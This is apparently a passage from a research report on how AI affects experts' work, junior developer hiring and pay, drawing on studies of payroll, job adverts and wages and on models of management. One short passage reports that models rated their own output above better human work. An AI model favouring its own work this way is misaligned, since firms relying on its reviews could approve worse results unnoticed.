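Even if machines check the code, someone has to decide what to try next. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this judgement in AI models on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, to separate judgement from coding skill. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

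Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched that standard with less than half the computing time, making it 2.3 times as efficient. The confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead could be small or very large. An average run cost about a thirtieth as much as a human one. The best models have doubled in efficiency about every three months since December 2025, but measured by their final scores, they have doubled only every 14.6 months. One likely reason is that a slightly better result late in a project can take a lot more computing, so a small lead in the score looks like a large saving in computing time.

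This is the strongest evidence here that the scarcity of experts won't last. Researchers take years to learn how to choose experiments, and an employer has little reason to pay a person 30 times as much as a model if the person does it no better. But Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models a fixed problem and a score to improve, and product decisions seldom come with either.

Models do less well when they have to pick the problem. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. In August 2026, Anthropic tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals people would prefer. Its Fable 5 model agreed with human researchers 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers agreed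 with one another about 77% of the time. The 60% and 77% figures are rough because the test used only 92 pairs of proposals.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the papers that people in the same fields later published. The agents were fairly good at finding the directions a field was taking but much worse at turning them into specific approaches. However, this kind of test rewards agreement with what people did next, so an agent would get little credit for an excellent idea that nobody else had. The findings suggest that people who choose what to work on are still scarce. But all three tests are about research, and a product manager's choices may be easier or harder to copy.

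Most expert jobs mix all these kinds of judgement. Epoch AI's staff tested models on work they do themselves, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard they expect of an employee. In October 2026, the best models met about 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the full standard on any task, and that the best, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, averaged 82%.

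Whether a score of 82% protects experts depends on how much work it takes to supply the rest. A firm can manage with a few well-paid reviewers if an expert can spot the missing part in ten minutes, but it still needs nearly as many experts as before if finding that part means redoing the analysis. Hong found that models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Someone who doesn't know the subject could easily miss these faults.

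The models also rated their own output above better work by people. A firm that used the same model to write and to review could approve the worse version without anyone noticing. For now, this is a reason to keep an expert as the final reviewer wherever a mistake would be expensive and no test or proof would catch it.

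## Hiring and employment of junior and senior developers

Since late 2022, employers have hired fewer young people for jobs that AI can help with, including software development, while keeping their experienced staff. Payroll and résumé data can show whether AI is affecting the labour market, but they are much less useful for estimating how much of the change AI caused.

### Payroll records by age and exposure

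*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs the payrolls of many American companies. It follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. It ranks occupations by AI exposure, using GPT-4's ratings of how much a language model could help with each task, and divides them into five groups. Software development is in the most exposed group, and plumbing and dishwashing are in the least exposed.

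| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed groups | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed groups | +10% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed groups | +10% |
| All ages, most exposed group | +4% |
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |

For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs in November 2022, there are now 89. That is 19% fewer than the 110 there would be if their numbers had kept pace with those of other young workers. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the growth in total employment rules out mass job losses at these firms.

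The gap comes from hiring, since young people in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave their employers since 2022, but employers have hired fewer of them. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that firms have good reasons to shrink by hiring less. Dismissals cost money and remove knowledge that staff need to use AI well, while ordinary turnover can reduce the workforce by the same amount in a few years.

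Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at how people use AI in each occupation, based on Anthropic's classification of conversations with Claude. In some, people hand over a whole task, and in others they use Claude to learn, check work or improve a draft. Youth employment fell most in occupations where people tend to hand over whole tasks, and this link weakened steadily with age. Among workers in their forties, employment grew slightly faster where people mostly worked alongside Claude. This fits the idea that AI substitutes for juniors and complements experts, though the complementary effect is small.

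Employers show little sign of competing harder for experts. Experienced workers in exposed jobs have done about as well as those in other jobs, though not clearly better, and base pay has changed little with age or exposure. The pay data exclude bonuses and company shares, which are often a large part of a senior developer's income.

### How the estimate went from 16% to 19%

An earlier version of the study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (November 2025), reported that employment of exposed workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% relative to others, while employment of experienced workers was stable. The new 19% figure measures something different.

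The 16% came from comparing more and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month. If a bank has a bad year and cuts hiring by a tenth in every department, its young programmers and young cashiers are equally affected, so the cut isn't counted as an effect of AI. The 19% isn't adjusted this way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that the gap on this newer measure was 15% in July 2025 and grew by four percentage points in 11 months.

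Meanwhile, the within-firm evidence has weakened. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the calculation from their first version, of August 2025, after adding newer data, improving how they match job titles to occupations and filling in some missing titles. The estimated fall for the most exposed fifth of occupations shrank from about 11% to 5%, which is not statistically significant. The fall for the next fifth is still about 12%. With looser rules about which firms to include, the falls are about 7% and 11%, both statistically significant.

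Education also complicates the comparison. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so comparing exposed jobs with the rest partly means comparing graduates with everyone else. Adjusting for education cuts the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18% to 9%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the adjustment could remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books and courses. Adjusting could also correctly remove the effect of something else that hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

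ADP's clients also tend to be larger than the average American firm. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 percentage points in the ADP data but about two in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. In professional, information and financial services, the two gaps were similar, at 23 and 21 points. The result is therefore more convincing for these industries, where many developers work, than for the country as a whole.

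### Total employment in software

Developers show the same split by age. According to the November 2025 version, employment of the youngest developers has fallen substantially since late 2022, while employment of older developers has held steady or grown. Young developers' base pay rose somewhat faster than older developers' for a time, though the difference has since narrowed. A growing expert premium would produce the opposite pattern, but the faster rise may only mean that firms stopped hiring the lowest-paid juniors, which raises the average pay of those who remain.

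The number of people who program for a living is still rising. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) used a monthly government survey of American households to track occupations in which programming is an important skill. These occupations employ about 3.7% of workers. Their employment growth had slowed sharply since ChatGPT launched, and The Decoder describes the rate as nearly halved.

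Part of that slowdown could come from weak industries, so Crane and Soto, who work at the Federal Reserve Board, calculated how many coders there would be if coders had remained the same share of each industry's workforce. If a tenth of coders work in banks and bank employment falls by 5%, for example, that alone should reduce the number of coders by 0.5%. After this adjustment, the number of coders was still growing about three percentage points a year more slowly than before ChatGPT. Demand for coders had therefore fallen relative to demand for other workers in the same industry.

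The Boston University research group TPRI (2026) argues that demand for software is elastic enough for lower prices to increase the employment of developers. Crane and Soto think this is more likely in the long run, since companies must first think of new products and build them.

The total number of developers can also rise while the number of juniors falls. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a large fall in their number barely affects the total. The total also excludes accountants and lawyers who now write software with AI, because the survey doesn't count them as coders. Demand for software could therefore boom without much of the new work going to people who program for a living.

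### What happens at firms that adopt generative AI

Payroll data can show that occupations exposed to AI lost young workers, but not whether the employers used AI. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms that adopted AI with firms that apparently did not, using LinkedIn profiles and job adverts covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms in all industries, up to early 2025.

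The researchers counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work. To identify these adverts, they searched for AI terms, then had a language model judge whether each job involved such work. Only 3.7% of firms qualified, but these employed about 16% of the workers. After ChatGPT's launch, people at these firms also began to mention AI much more often in their LinkedIn profiles, which suggests that the firms counted as adopters were using AI.

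Junior employment followed nearly the same path from 2015 to 2022 at firms that adopted AI and firms that did not. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters was about 9% lower than at other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters for years, and this did not visibly change after 2022. The junior losses were larger in the occupations most exposed to AI.

As in the payroll data, the cause was reduced hiring, not dismissals. Adopters hired about four fewer juniors per quarter than they otherwise would have, and fewer juniors left their jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe this as a fall in hiring of about 80%, but they appear to divide by the average for all firms, about five hires a quarter. Adopters are more than four times as large as the average firm, so if they hire in proportion to their size, four fewer hires is a fall of roughly a fifth.

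Tasks that AI can do also became less common in adopters' adverts for junior jobs, but not in their adverts for senior jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested whether AI was letting juniors take over tasks that used to belong to seniors, and found no sign of it. This is evidence against the prediction that AI narrows the gap between beginners and experts by letting beginners do expert work, though the data come from before coding agents were common.

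The decline began in the first quarter of 2023, within months of ChatGPT's launch. This early start is hard to explain because AI could then replace very little of a junior's work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected AI to do those jobs soon, and it is easier not to hire someone than to dismiss them later. If those firms overestimated AI, junior hiring could recover. But technology companies were also struggling in early 2023 for reasons unrelated to AI.

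Hosseini and Lichtinger lined up firms by the date of their first advert for an AI integrator, to separate the effect of AI from that of the slump. Junior employment didn't diverge in the two years before that date, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8% lower after eight quarters. This makes a general slump a less likely explanation, but another cause, such as a new strategy of running a leaner company, could still have led a firm both to adopt AI and to stop hiring juniors.

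Raymond and Dillon's finding that large firms hired fewer junior engineers after adopting Copilot points the same way, and it concerns software engineers specifically.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and taxes

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates make it more expensive to fund software that won't earn money for years, so companies might have cut junior hiring even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how strongly employment in each occupation had responded to earlier rate changes, and the employment gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI hardly changed. But those responses date from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make goods, so they may be a poor guide to software.

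Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms that later adopted AI had not been unusually sensitive to interest rates between 2015 and 2021, although rates moved much less in those years than in 2022 and 2023. The best evidence against the interest-rate explanation is that the gap for young workers kept widening after rates levelled off and started to fall.

Over-hiring by technology companies during the pandemic could also have produced part of the gap, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise by November 2022. If over-hiring were the only cause, the fall should have stopped there, but it continued for about another 17 points.

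A change in American tax law also made developers more expensive. From 2022, companies could no longer deduct the full cost of developing software in the year they paid for it. Before the change, a start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers owed no tax on profits. If it could deduct only a tenth of that cost in the first year, it owed tax on $900,000 that it had already spent. In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States, but the gap for exposed young workers kept widening over the following year.

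Brynjolfsson and colleagues find almost the same gap when they leave out computer occupations, and a slightly smaller one when they leave out technology firms. A slump in technology or a tax on software development therefore can't explain why young people lost ground in other exposed jobs, such as customer service. But this test can't show why software companies hire fewer juniors, because it excludes them. Over-hiring and taxes could still account for part of the fall among developers.

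The effects of the tax change are especially hard to separate from those of AI. The change made developers more expensive relative to accountants at the same firm, so neither Crane and Soto's industry adjustment nor a comparison within firms would remove its effects. But it applied to senior developers as well as juniors, so it can't explain the age gap unless firms responded mainly by hiring less. Hosseini and Lichtinger's comparison is more useful here because the tax change applied both to firms that adopted AI and to those that didn't.

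Geographic differences don't show whether AI is the cause either. Young people in jobs exposed to AI lost the most ground in states where people use Claude most, as we would expect if AI were responsible. But by region, their losses were largest in the West, where a technology slump would also do the most damage because the region has many technology companies.

Remote work may also affect junior hiring, since juniors are harder to train at a distance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that other economists, using online profiles and job adverts, found that remote work accounted for much of AI's apparent effect on junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same analysis on the ADP data, AI exposure remained important but remote work did not. Neither result is secure, because the data sets disagree so much.

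### Findings from France and Canada

Evidence from other countries could help separate these explanations, because American tax law can't explain a fall in hiring there. For France, the Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest, though some trends could be linked to AI.

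French firms expect somewhat larger effects in the future. Genre and Parpais describe an early 2026 survey of about 7,000 firms. Two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, and the firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused a decline in youth hiring in Canada, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that the labour market was weak for newcomers in general. This doesn't directly contradict the American result, because youth hiring can fall everywhere and still fall further in exposed jobs, but it is a reason not to attribute the whole decline to AI.

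### Where future experts will come from

Hiring fewer juniors now means having fewer experts years later. Suppose an industry has 1,000 senior developers and 40 leave each year. Firms hire 50 juniors a year, and 40 of those 50 become seniors six years later, so the number of seniors stays the same.

If firms halve their junior hiring starting in 2023, the number of seniors stays the same until 2029, because the people who will replace those leaving are already working as juniors. After that, only 20 new seniors arrive each year, while 4% of the existing ones leave. By the end of 2033, there are about 908 seniors, or 9% fewer. If junior hiring falls by 19% instead, there are about 3.5% fewer.

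Even a small shortage can have a large effect on pay. In the first scenario of the earlier example, experts earned $160 an hour when their number was fixed and customers bid for their time. With 9% fewer experts, their rate would rise to about $172 if the elasticity of demand were 1.5. It would rise to about $227 at an elasticity of 0.3, because customers would pay far more rather than go without. The shortage would be worse if the industry needed more seniors each year.

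But AI could easily make up for the missing experts. If it cut the expert hours in each feature by about 9% over those 11 years, the remaining experts could finish as many features as before. That is a small reduction given how quickly agents have improved at tasks that recently needed an expert. The shortage would therefore last only if AI stopped improving at design and review, or if demand for software grew much faster than AI reduced the work per feature.

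Juniors who do get jobs may also learn less. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 mostly junior developers were asked to complete tasks with a Python library they had never used. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked by hand. The assistant didn't make them significantly faster either. Developers who asked it to explain things learned more than those who let it do the work.

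The experiment was short, and developers who learn less from each task might still learn as much in a year by doing more tasks. But reviewers need to be able to find faults in code, and juniors are unlikely to learn this if an agent finds and fixes every fault for them. A company could have juniors explain an agent's changes before merging them, though this would take up some of the time that AI saves.

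At the firms Hosseini and Lichtinger studied, juniors who already had jobs were promoted slightly more often after their employers adopted AI. This suggests that they could still move up to senior work in early 2025. But a promotion doesn't prove that someone has learned to judge a difficult design, and the figures exclude people these firms never hired.

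## What employers pay for experience

If experienced developers have become scarcer, employers should be paying more for them relative to juniors. Advertised pay has risen fastest in the jobs most exposed to AI, but much of that rise comes from employers advertising fewer junior jobs, which raises the average even if no job pays more. Studies that try to compare similar jobs disagree about whether AI has raised or lowered pay. There is better evidence that juniors in exposed jobs have done worse than seniors.

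### Why average advertised pay has risen

In September 2026, Jack Kennedy of the job site Indeed published an analysis of American job adverts that state a salary. Four-Leaf, a company that sells interview coaching, describes the results in detail in *Is AI pushing pay down?* (2026). Kennedy ranked occupations by how many of their required skills generative AI could perform or change. Since 2021, advertised pay has risen about 46% in the third of occupations most exposed to AI, which includes software development, and 25% in the least exposed third, which includes nursing, cleaning and food service. Pay in the two groups rose at a similar rate for the first year after ChatGPT's launch, and the gap opened around 2024.

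Moderately exposed jobs gained 41%, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Is Cutting Jobs While AI-Exposed Pay Rises* (2026). The most exposed jobs gained only five percentage points more than that, while the least exposed gained 16 points less. Something other than AI may be holding back pay in the least exposed jobs. Many of them pay by the hour, for example, and Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that advertised pay for hourly jobs grew 1.7% in the year to early 2026, compared with 2.9% for jobs with an annual salary.

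The mix of jobs on offer also changed. In the most exposed occupations, entry-level jobs fell from 29% of the adverts in 2021 to 10% in 2026, while senior jobs rose from 22% to 47%. Suppose pay at each level had stayed the same throughout:

| Level | Pay in both years | Share of adverts in 2021 | Share of adverts in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | $80,000 | 29% | 10% |
| Middle | $120,000 | 49% | 43% |
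| Senior | $170,000 | 22% | 47% |
| Average pay | | $119,400 | $139,500 |

If pay for each job stayed the same, the shift towards senior jobs would raise average pay in the most exposed occupations by 17%. The least exposed occupations shifted about a third as much, which would raise their average by about 6% at the same pay levels. Without these shifts, pay would have grown by about 25% in the most exposed occupations and 18% in the least exposed, reducing the gap from 21 percentage points to about seven.

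Those pay levels are invented, but Kennedy's own adjustments also shrink the gap. Allowing for the mix of occupations, advertised pay in exposed occupations grew an estimated 5.7% more after ChatGPT than it otherwise would have. The estimate falls to 4.7% when comparing the same job titles over time. It falls to 2.4%, which is not statistically significant, when the mix of seniority in each occupation is held constant.

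Kennedy warns that the 2.4% figure may be too low, because if AI is the reason employers want more senior people, holding seniority constant removes part of AI's effect. It is still the most useful of the three figures for judging the expert wage premium, because an employer who replaces an $80,000 job with a $170,000 one is hiring a more senior person, not paying more for the same experience.

A larger senior share also doesn't mean that employers want more senior people. If employers cut the total number of adverts from 100 to 47 but keep all 22 for senior jobs, the senior share rises from 22% to 47%. *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (Berger, 2026) reports that the number of adverts on Indeed did fall, year on year, for almost four years before levelling off in September 2026.

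AI may not be the main reason for the decline in job adverts. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, found that adverts for occupations exposed to AI began to fall relative to others before 2022, and found no clear further change in the trend after ChatGPT's launch. InContext's *Is AI affecting Indiana's labor market?* describes the same early decline in Indiana and suggests that it may be a reversal of a hiring surge after the pandemic. Advertised pay in Indiana has also risen faster in exposed occupations than in others.

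### Apollo's finding that exposed workers lost ground

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They work for Apollo Global Management, an investment firm that may hold investments affected by the paper's findings. They combined official pay figures for 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 with records of the tasks people do with Claude. After 2023, real pay (pay after inflation) grew about 6.7% less in occupations highly exposed to AI than in others. They found no significant effect on employment and suggest that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff.

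Among the best-paid quarter of occupations, the effect on pay was not statistically significant. That fits the idea that expertise protects people, but the main result is too fragile to be strong evidence for it. Only 11 of the 321 occupations count as highly exposed, meaning people use AI for at least half of the work. The 11 include computer programmers but not software developers. With the cut-off at 40% instead of 50%, the effect shrinks to 1.9%. At 60%, it is 1.7% and no longer significant. Edlich and Slok describe their main estimate as lying between these two, but it is more than three times as large as either.

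They also report an estimate for blue-collar jobs, although none of the 11 occupations is blue-collar, so at least some of their results must use the exposure score rather than the cut-off. If the 6.7% figure also uses the score, it is the predicted difference between a job in which people use AI for everything and one in which they never use it, though the highest score for any real occupation is 75%.

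According to the paper's appendix, real pay rose in four of the 11 occupations and fell in seven between 2022 and 2024. Pay fell by an average of 0.9% in the 11 occupations and rose by an average of 0.4% across all 321. This simpler comparison gives a gap of 1.3 percentage points, much closer to the smaller estimates.

The official survey, *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*, also measures sudden changes poorly. The government collects answers from about 1.1 million workplaces over three years. If a third of them answer each year and pay in an occupation drops by 6% in the last year, the published figure falls by only about 2%, unless statisticians correct the older answers. Pay can also seem to change when it has not, because a different set of employers answered. In the data Edlich and Slok used, real pay rose 33% for fashion designers in two years and fell 52% for radio announcers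 and disc jockeys. Hardly anyone in those jobs can have had a raise or cut that large. With 11 exposed occupations, a few swings like these could determine the result.

Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute told CNBC that the sample was too small to be convincing, according to 凤凰网's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese news report. He added that companies that save money on software may spend it on other workers. If developers' pay stays level while everyone else's rises by 3%, developers fall 3% behind without a pay cut. The economist Daron Acemoglu told CNBC there was no convincing evidence yet that AI had significantly changed pay in any industry or group, but he expects AI to affect American workers more through lower pay than through fewer jobs.

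### Pay for different jobs in the same firm

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) provides stronger evidence that pay in exposed jobs fell behind pay in less exposed ones. It covers information, finance, professional services and other knowledge industries, using the official survey and data from Revelio, a company that collects online résumés and job adverts. It uses the Revelio data to compare more and less exposed jobs in the same firm and year.

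The table shows how much pay fell in an occupation near the top of the exposure range (the 90th percentile) relative to one near the bottom (the 10th).

| Measure of real pay | Relative change since 2022 |
|---|---|
| Median pay of all staff, to 2025 | −4.9% |
| Advertised pay, to 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting pay in new jobs, to 2026 | −10.8% |

Changes in the education and experience of new hires explain little of the fall in starting pay. Revelio partly estimates starting pay from details such as job title and location, but the fall in advertised pay doesn't depend on those estimates. The result for all staff is less certain. Azar and colleagues weighted some occupations more heavily to make the exposed and unexposed groups more alike, and without this weighting the effect is only about a quarter as large.

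Kennedy found a small gain in advertised pay for exposed jobs, while Azar and colleagues found a large loss. Their choice of comparison could explain the difference. Suppose a software company raises its developers' pay by 10% and its maintenance workers' by 15%, while a hospital raises its nurses' pay by 5%. The developers' pay rises relative to the nurses' but falls relative to the maintenance workers'. Kennedy compared occupations across the whole economy, so good or bad years in particular industries can distort the result. Azar and colleagues removed firm-wide effects, including any raise that a company gives all its staff because AI has made it more profitable.

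### Whether the gap between juniors and seniors has grown

Azar and colleagues also estimated that by 2026, exposure had lowered starting pay by about 7.5% for junior jobs and 3.2% for mid-level ones. Their estimate for senior jobs, a fall of 1.8%, was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect was largest for people over 40 in junior jobs, so holding a junior job mattered more than being young.

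Between 2018 and 2026, a typical senior job in these industries started at about 2.8 times the pay of a junior one. Applying the two estimates raises that ratio to about 3.0 in jobs highly exposed to AI. On this evidence, AI has raised the ratio by about 6%, but only because juniors lost a larger share of their pay than seniors did. The figures cover all knowledge workers, and the ratio may differ for developers.

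Kennedy's job adverts give weaker support. Since 2021, entry-level pay has grown only two points more in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed, while the difference for senior jobs is large. But measured from 2022, just before ChatGPT could have had an effect, the difference is about five points at entry level and fairly similar at the other levels. Much of the advantage for seniors therefore seems to have arisen before AI could have caused it. Most of the estimates behind this pattern are also not statistically significant.

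In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, compared the pay of experienced workers and beginners in 205 occupations. In the median occupation, experienced workers earn 40% more. The difference is less than 10% for fast-food cooks and more than 100% for lawyers and credit analysts. Davis found no overall link between AI exposure and pay growth since 2022. But for each standard deviation of additional exposure, pay grew about 0.2 percentage points a year faster in the occupations that reward experience most, and 0.28 points a year more slowly in those that do not reward it at all.

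Davis concludes that experience is becoming more valuable in exposed occupations. The analysis shows that pay grew faster in exposed occupations that already rewarded experience. It does not quite establish that the reward for experience grew, because it uses a single estimate of that reward for each occupation.

### Official pay figures for software jobs

Edlich and Slok's appendix includes several software occupations. Official statistics distinguish programmers, who mainly write and test code to a specification, from software developers, who also design the software.

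| Occupation | Share of work people do with AI | Change in jobs, 2022–24 | Change in real pay, 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 75% | −17.2% | −6.1% |
| Software testers and quality analysts | 52% | +1.7% | −2.9% |
| Web developers | 48% | −11.0% | +5.1% |
| Software developers | 29% | +7.8% | +1.3% |

Software developers' pay rose about 8% relative to programmers' pay in two years, as the worked example near the start would predict, since programmers do most of the cheap coding hours and developers do more of the expert design. But relative pay could also have shifted because employers gave their best programmers the title of developer, which would lower average pay among the remaining programmers even if nobody took a cut. Web developers' jobs became fewer while their pay rose, as happened to accounting clerks, and this doesn't fit a simple explanation based on exposure.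 The figures also end before coding agents became common.

Davis reports that average weekly pay at companies that design computer systems rose 16.7% after autumn 2022, compared with 7.5% nationally, while employment there fell by 5%. Losing juniors would explain some of the rise. If everyone who left had earned 60% of the average, their departure would have raised average pay by about 2%, much less than the nine-point gap with national pay growth. Companies may also have replaced departing juniors with seniors, which would raise the average further without reducing employment.

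### New hires and existing staff

Job adverts show what employers offer new hires, and pay for existing staff usually changes more slowly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had responded to AI mainly by changing how many people they employ, rather than how much they pay them. Azar and colleagues also found a smaller effect on all staff than on new hires.

New hires' pay takes time to affect average pay because firms replace only some of their workers each year. Before ChatGPT, about 16% of workers in the study by Azar and colleagues left their employer each year. If a firm replaces them with people who earn 10.8% less, its average pay falls by about 1.7% in the first year. A shortage of experts would also take time to raise average pay, since most experts would still be on salaries agreed before the shortage.

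An offer from another employer can speed up a raise. A senior developer who earns $170,000 and could earn $200,000 elsewhere has a good argument for more pay. But in highly exposed jobs, direct moves to another employer have fallen by about 29% relative to their usual rate. People at every level, including seniors, became less likely to leave. If companies were competing hard for experts, seniors should be moving more often, unless their employers were matching most outside offers.

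SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in summer 2026. About 9% said they had received a promotion or other advancement that they linked to AI, three times as many as said they had lost a job to it. These are workers' own explanations, and workers can't easily know whether they would have been promoted anyway.

### Pay for AI skills and for AI researchers

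Employers also pay for skill with AI, which is different from long experience in software. Azar and colleagues found that people who listed generative AI skills on their professional profiles had starting salaries 8% to 9% higher than others in the same occupation, firm and city. The skills may not be the cause, because people who list them may be more capable or ambitious in other ways.

Starting pay was also lower where more workers had these skills. By one estimate, it was about 3% lower where 20% of workers listed them than where none did. At a share of about 54%, the difference would cancel out the premium for having the skills. These are correlations, and few workplaces may be close to that level, but the pattern fits a skill that people can learn quickly.

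The pay of leading AI researchers is an even worse guide to what ordinary developers earn. AI companies have reportedly offered a handful of researchers packages worth tens of millions of dollars. Suppose a company has 1,000 technical staff on $200,000 each, and ten of them move to packages of $20 million. Average pay nearly doubles, to $398,000, but 99% of the staff earn the same as before. The median stays at $200,000, so it is a much better measure of what experience is worth to most people.

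Official figures show that the number of computer and information research scientists grew by 13.9% between 2022 and 2024, while their average real pay fell by 9%. Newcomers on lower salaries may explain the fall, but the figures do not show a general boom in research pay during those years. They end before the largest reported offers.

### Why more productive developers may not earn more

A tool can make developers more productive and still lower their pay if it lets more people do the work. Suppose a shop wants a simple program to track its stock. Before AI, a developer would take 40 hours at $60 an hour and charge $2,400. AI cuts the work to 20 hours, but an office worker who normally earns $30 an hour can now do it just as quickly and might accept $600. A developer who matches that price produces twice as many programs per hour but earns half as much per hour, and the shop saves $1,800.

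The office worker is less of a threat to the expert if the shop wants a billing system. A billing mistake could go unnoticed for months and cost thousands, so the shop still needs an expert to review the code.

Weak competition between employers can also keep pay below the value of the work, because a firm can cut pay without losing many people. Azar and colleagues measured how strongly people's decisions to leave depend on pay. In the most exposed fifth of jobs, 1% higher pay went with about 5.2% fewer departures before ChatGPT and 2.9% fewer afterwards.

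A standard formula turns these figures into an estimate of pay:

(value of the work − pay) ÷ pay = 1 ÷ (2 × percentage change in departures for each 1% change in pay)

The right-hand side rises from about 9.7% to 17%. Someone whose work is worth $100 an hour would therefore have earned about $91 before ChatGPT and $85 after. If AI also raised the value of the work by 10%, to $110, pay would be $94, only about 3% more than before ChatGPT.

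Azar and colleagues present such calculations as an illustration, because the formula ignores factors such as benefits and individual bargaining. They also can't tell whether employers gained power over workers or wanted less of the work that AI can do. But in the jobs most exposed to AI, senior workers' decisions to leave became less sensitive to pay too. Experts may therefore be producing more value for their employers without the outside offers they need to claim a share of it.

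## How AI changes the number of managers in economic models

Firms pay experienced people in large part to answer others' questions and decide what to do when something unusual happens. Economists have modelled this part of management since 2000. In their models, AI can reduce or increase the number of managers, depending on what the AI does and how much more work people take on.

### Managers as people who handle exceptions

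Luis Garicano proposed the theory of the knowledge hierarchy, which *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) reviews along with later work. Every job involves problems, and some are much more common than others. Since it would cost too much to teach everyone to solve all of them, a firm teaches its workers the common ones. Workers pass anything they can't solve to a manager, who has learned the rarer ones. If the manager can't solve it either, the manager passes it up another level.

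A firm does best when workers know how to solve common problems and managers spend their time on rare ones. Suppose instead that a manager knew how to fix a common fault and a worker knew how to fix a rare one. If they swapped, training would cost the same and the firm would solve the same problems, but workers would ask for help less often.

The span of control follows from how much time those exceptions take. Suppose each worker takes on q problems in a given period and solves a share z of them alone. The worker passes up the other q × (1 − z), and each one uses a share h of the manager's time for that period. A manager with n workers is fully occupied when n × h × q × (1 − z) = 1, so

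n = 1 ÷ (h × q × (1 − z))

In Garicano's version, each worker takes on one problem per period, so q is 1. Including q allows for the possibility that AI leads people to attempt more work.

With h at 0.2, q at 1 and z at 0.5, each worker uses a tenth of the manager's time, so the manager can support ten workers. If AI raises z to 0.8, the manager can support 25. But if AI also triples q, the number of problems each worker takes on, the manager can support only about eight, fewer than before AI.

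| | Span of control | Managers for 100 workers | Managers for 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Workers solve 80% of problems alone | 25 | 4 | 4 |
| They also take on three times as many | 8.3 | 12 | 4 |

A tool can therefore make every worker more capable and still leave managers busier. In this example, each manager still supervises ten workers if each worker takes on 2.5 times as many problems.

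But a firm can need fewer managers even when each has a narrower span. In the last row, 33 workers handle the 100 problems that used to need 100 workers, and they need only four managers. The firm needs more managers than before only if its total work grows more than 2.5-fold. Whether it grows that much depends on the elasticity of demand, as it did for experts in the earlier worked example.

A manager's knowledge is also worth more on a larger team. If a manager learns to solve an additional 1% of problems, a team of ten workers who each take on one problem per period solves 0.1 more problems per period, and a team of 25 solves 0.25 more. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg use this to explain why better communication since the late 1980s raised pay at the top. The best managers could lead larger teams, while people who narrowly missed becoming managers fell behind in pay.

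### AI that works and AI that only advises

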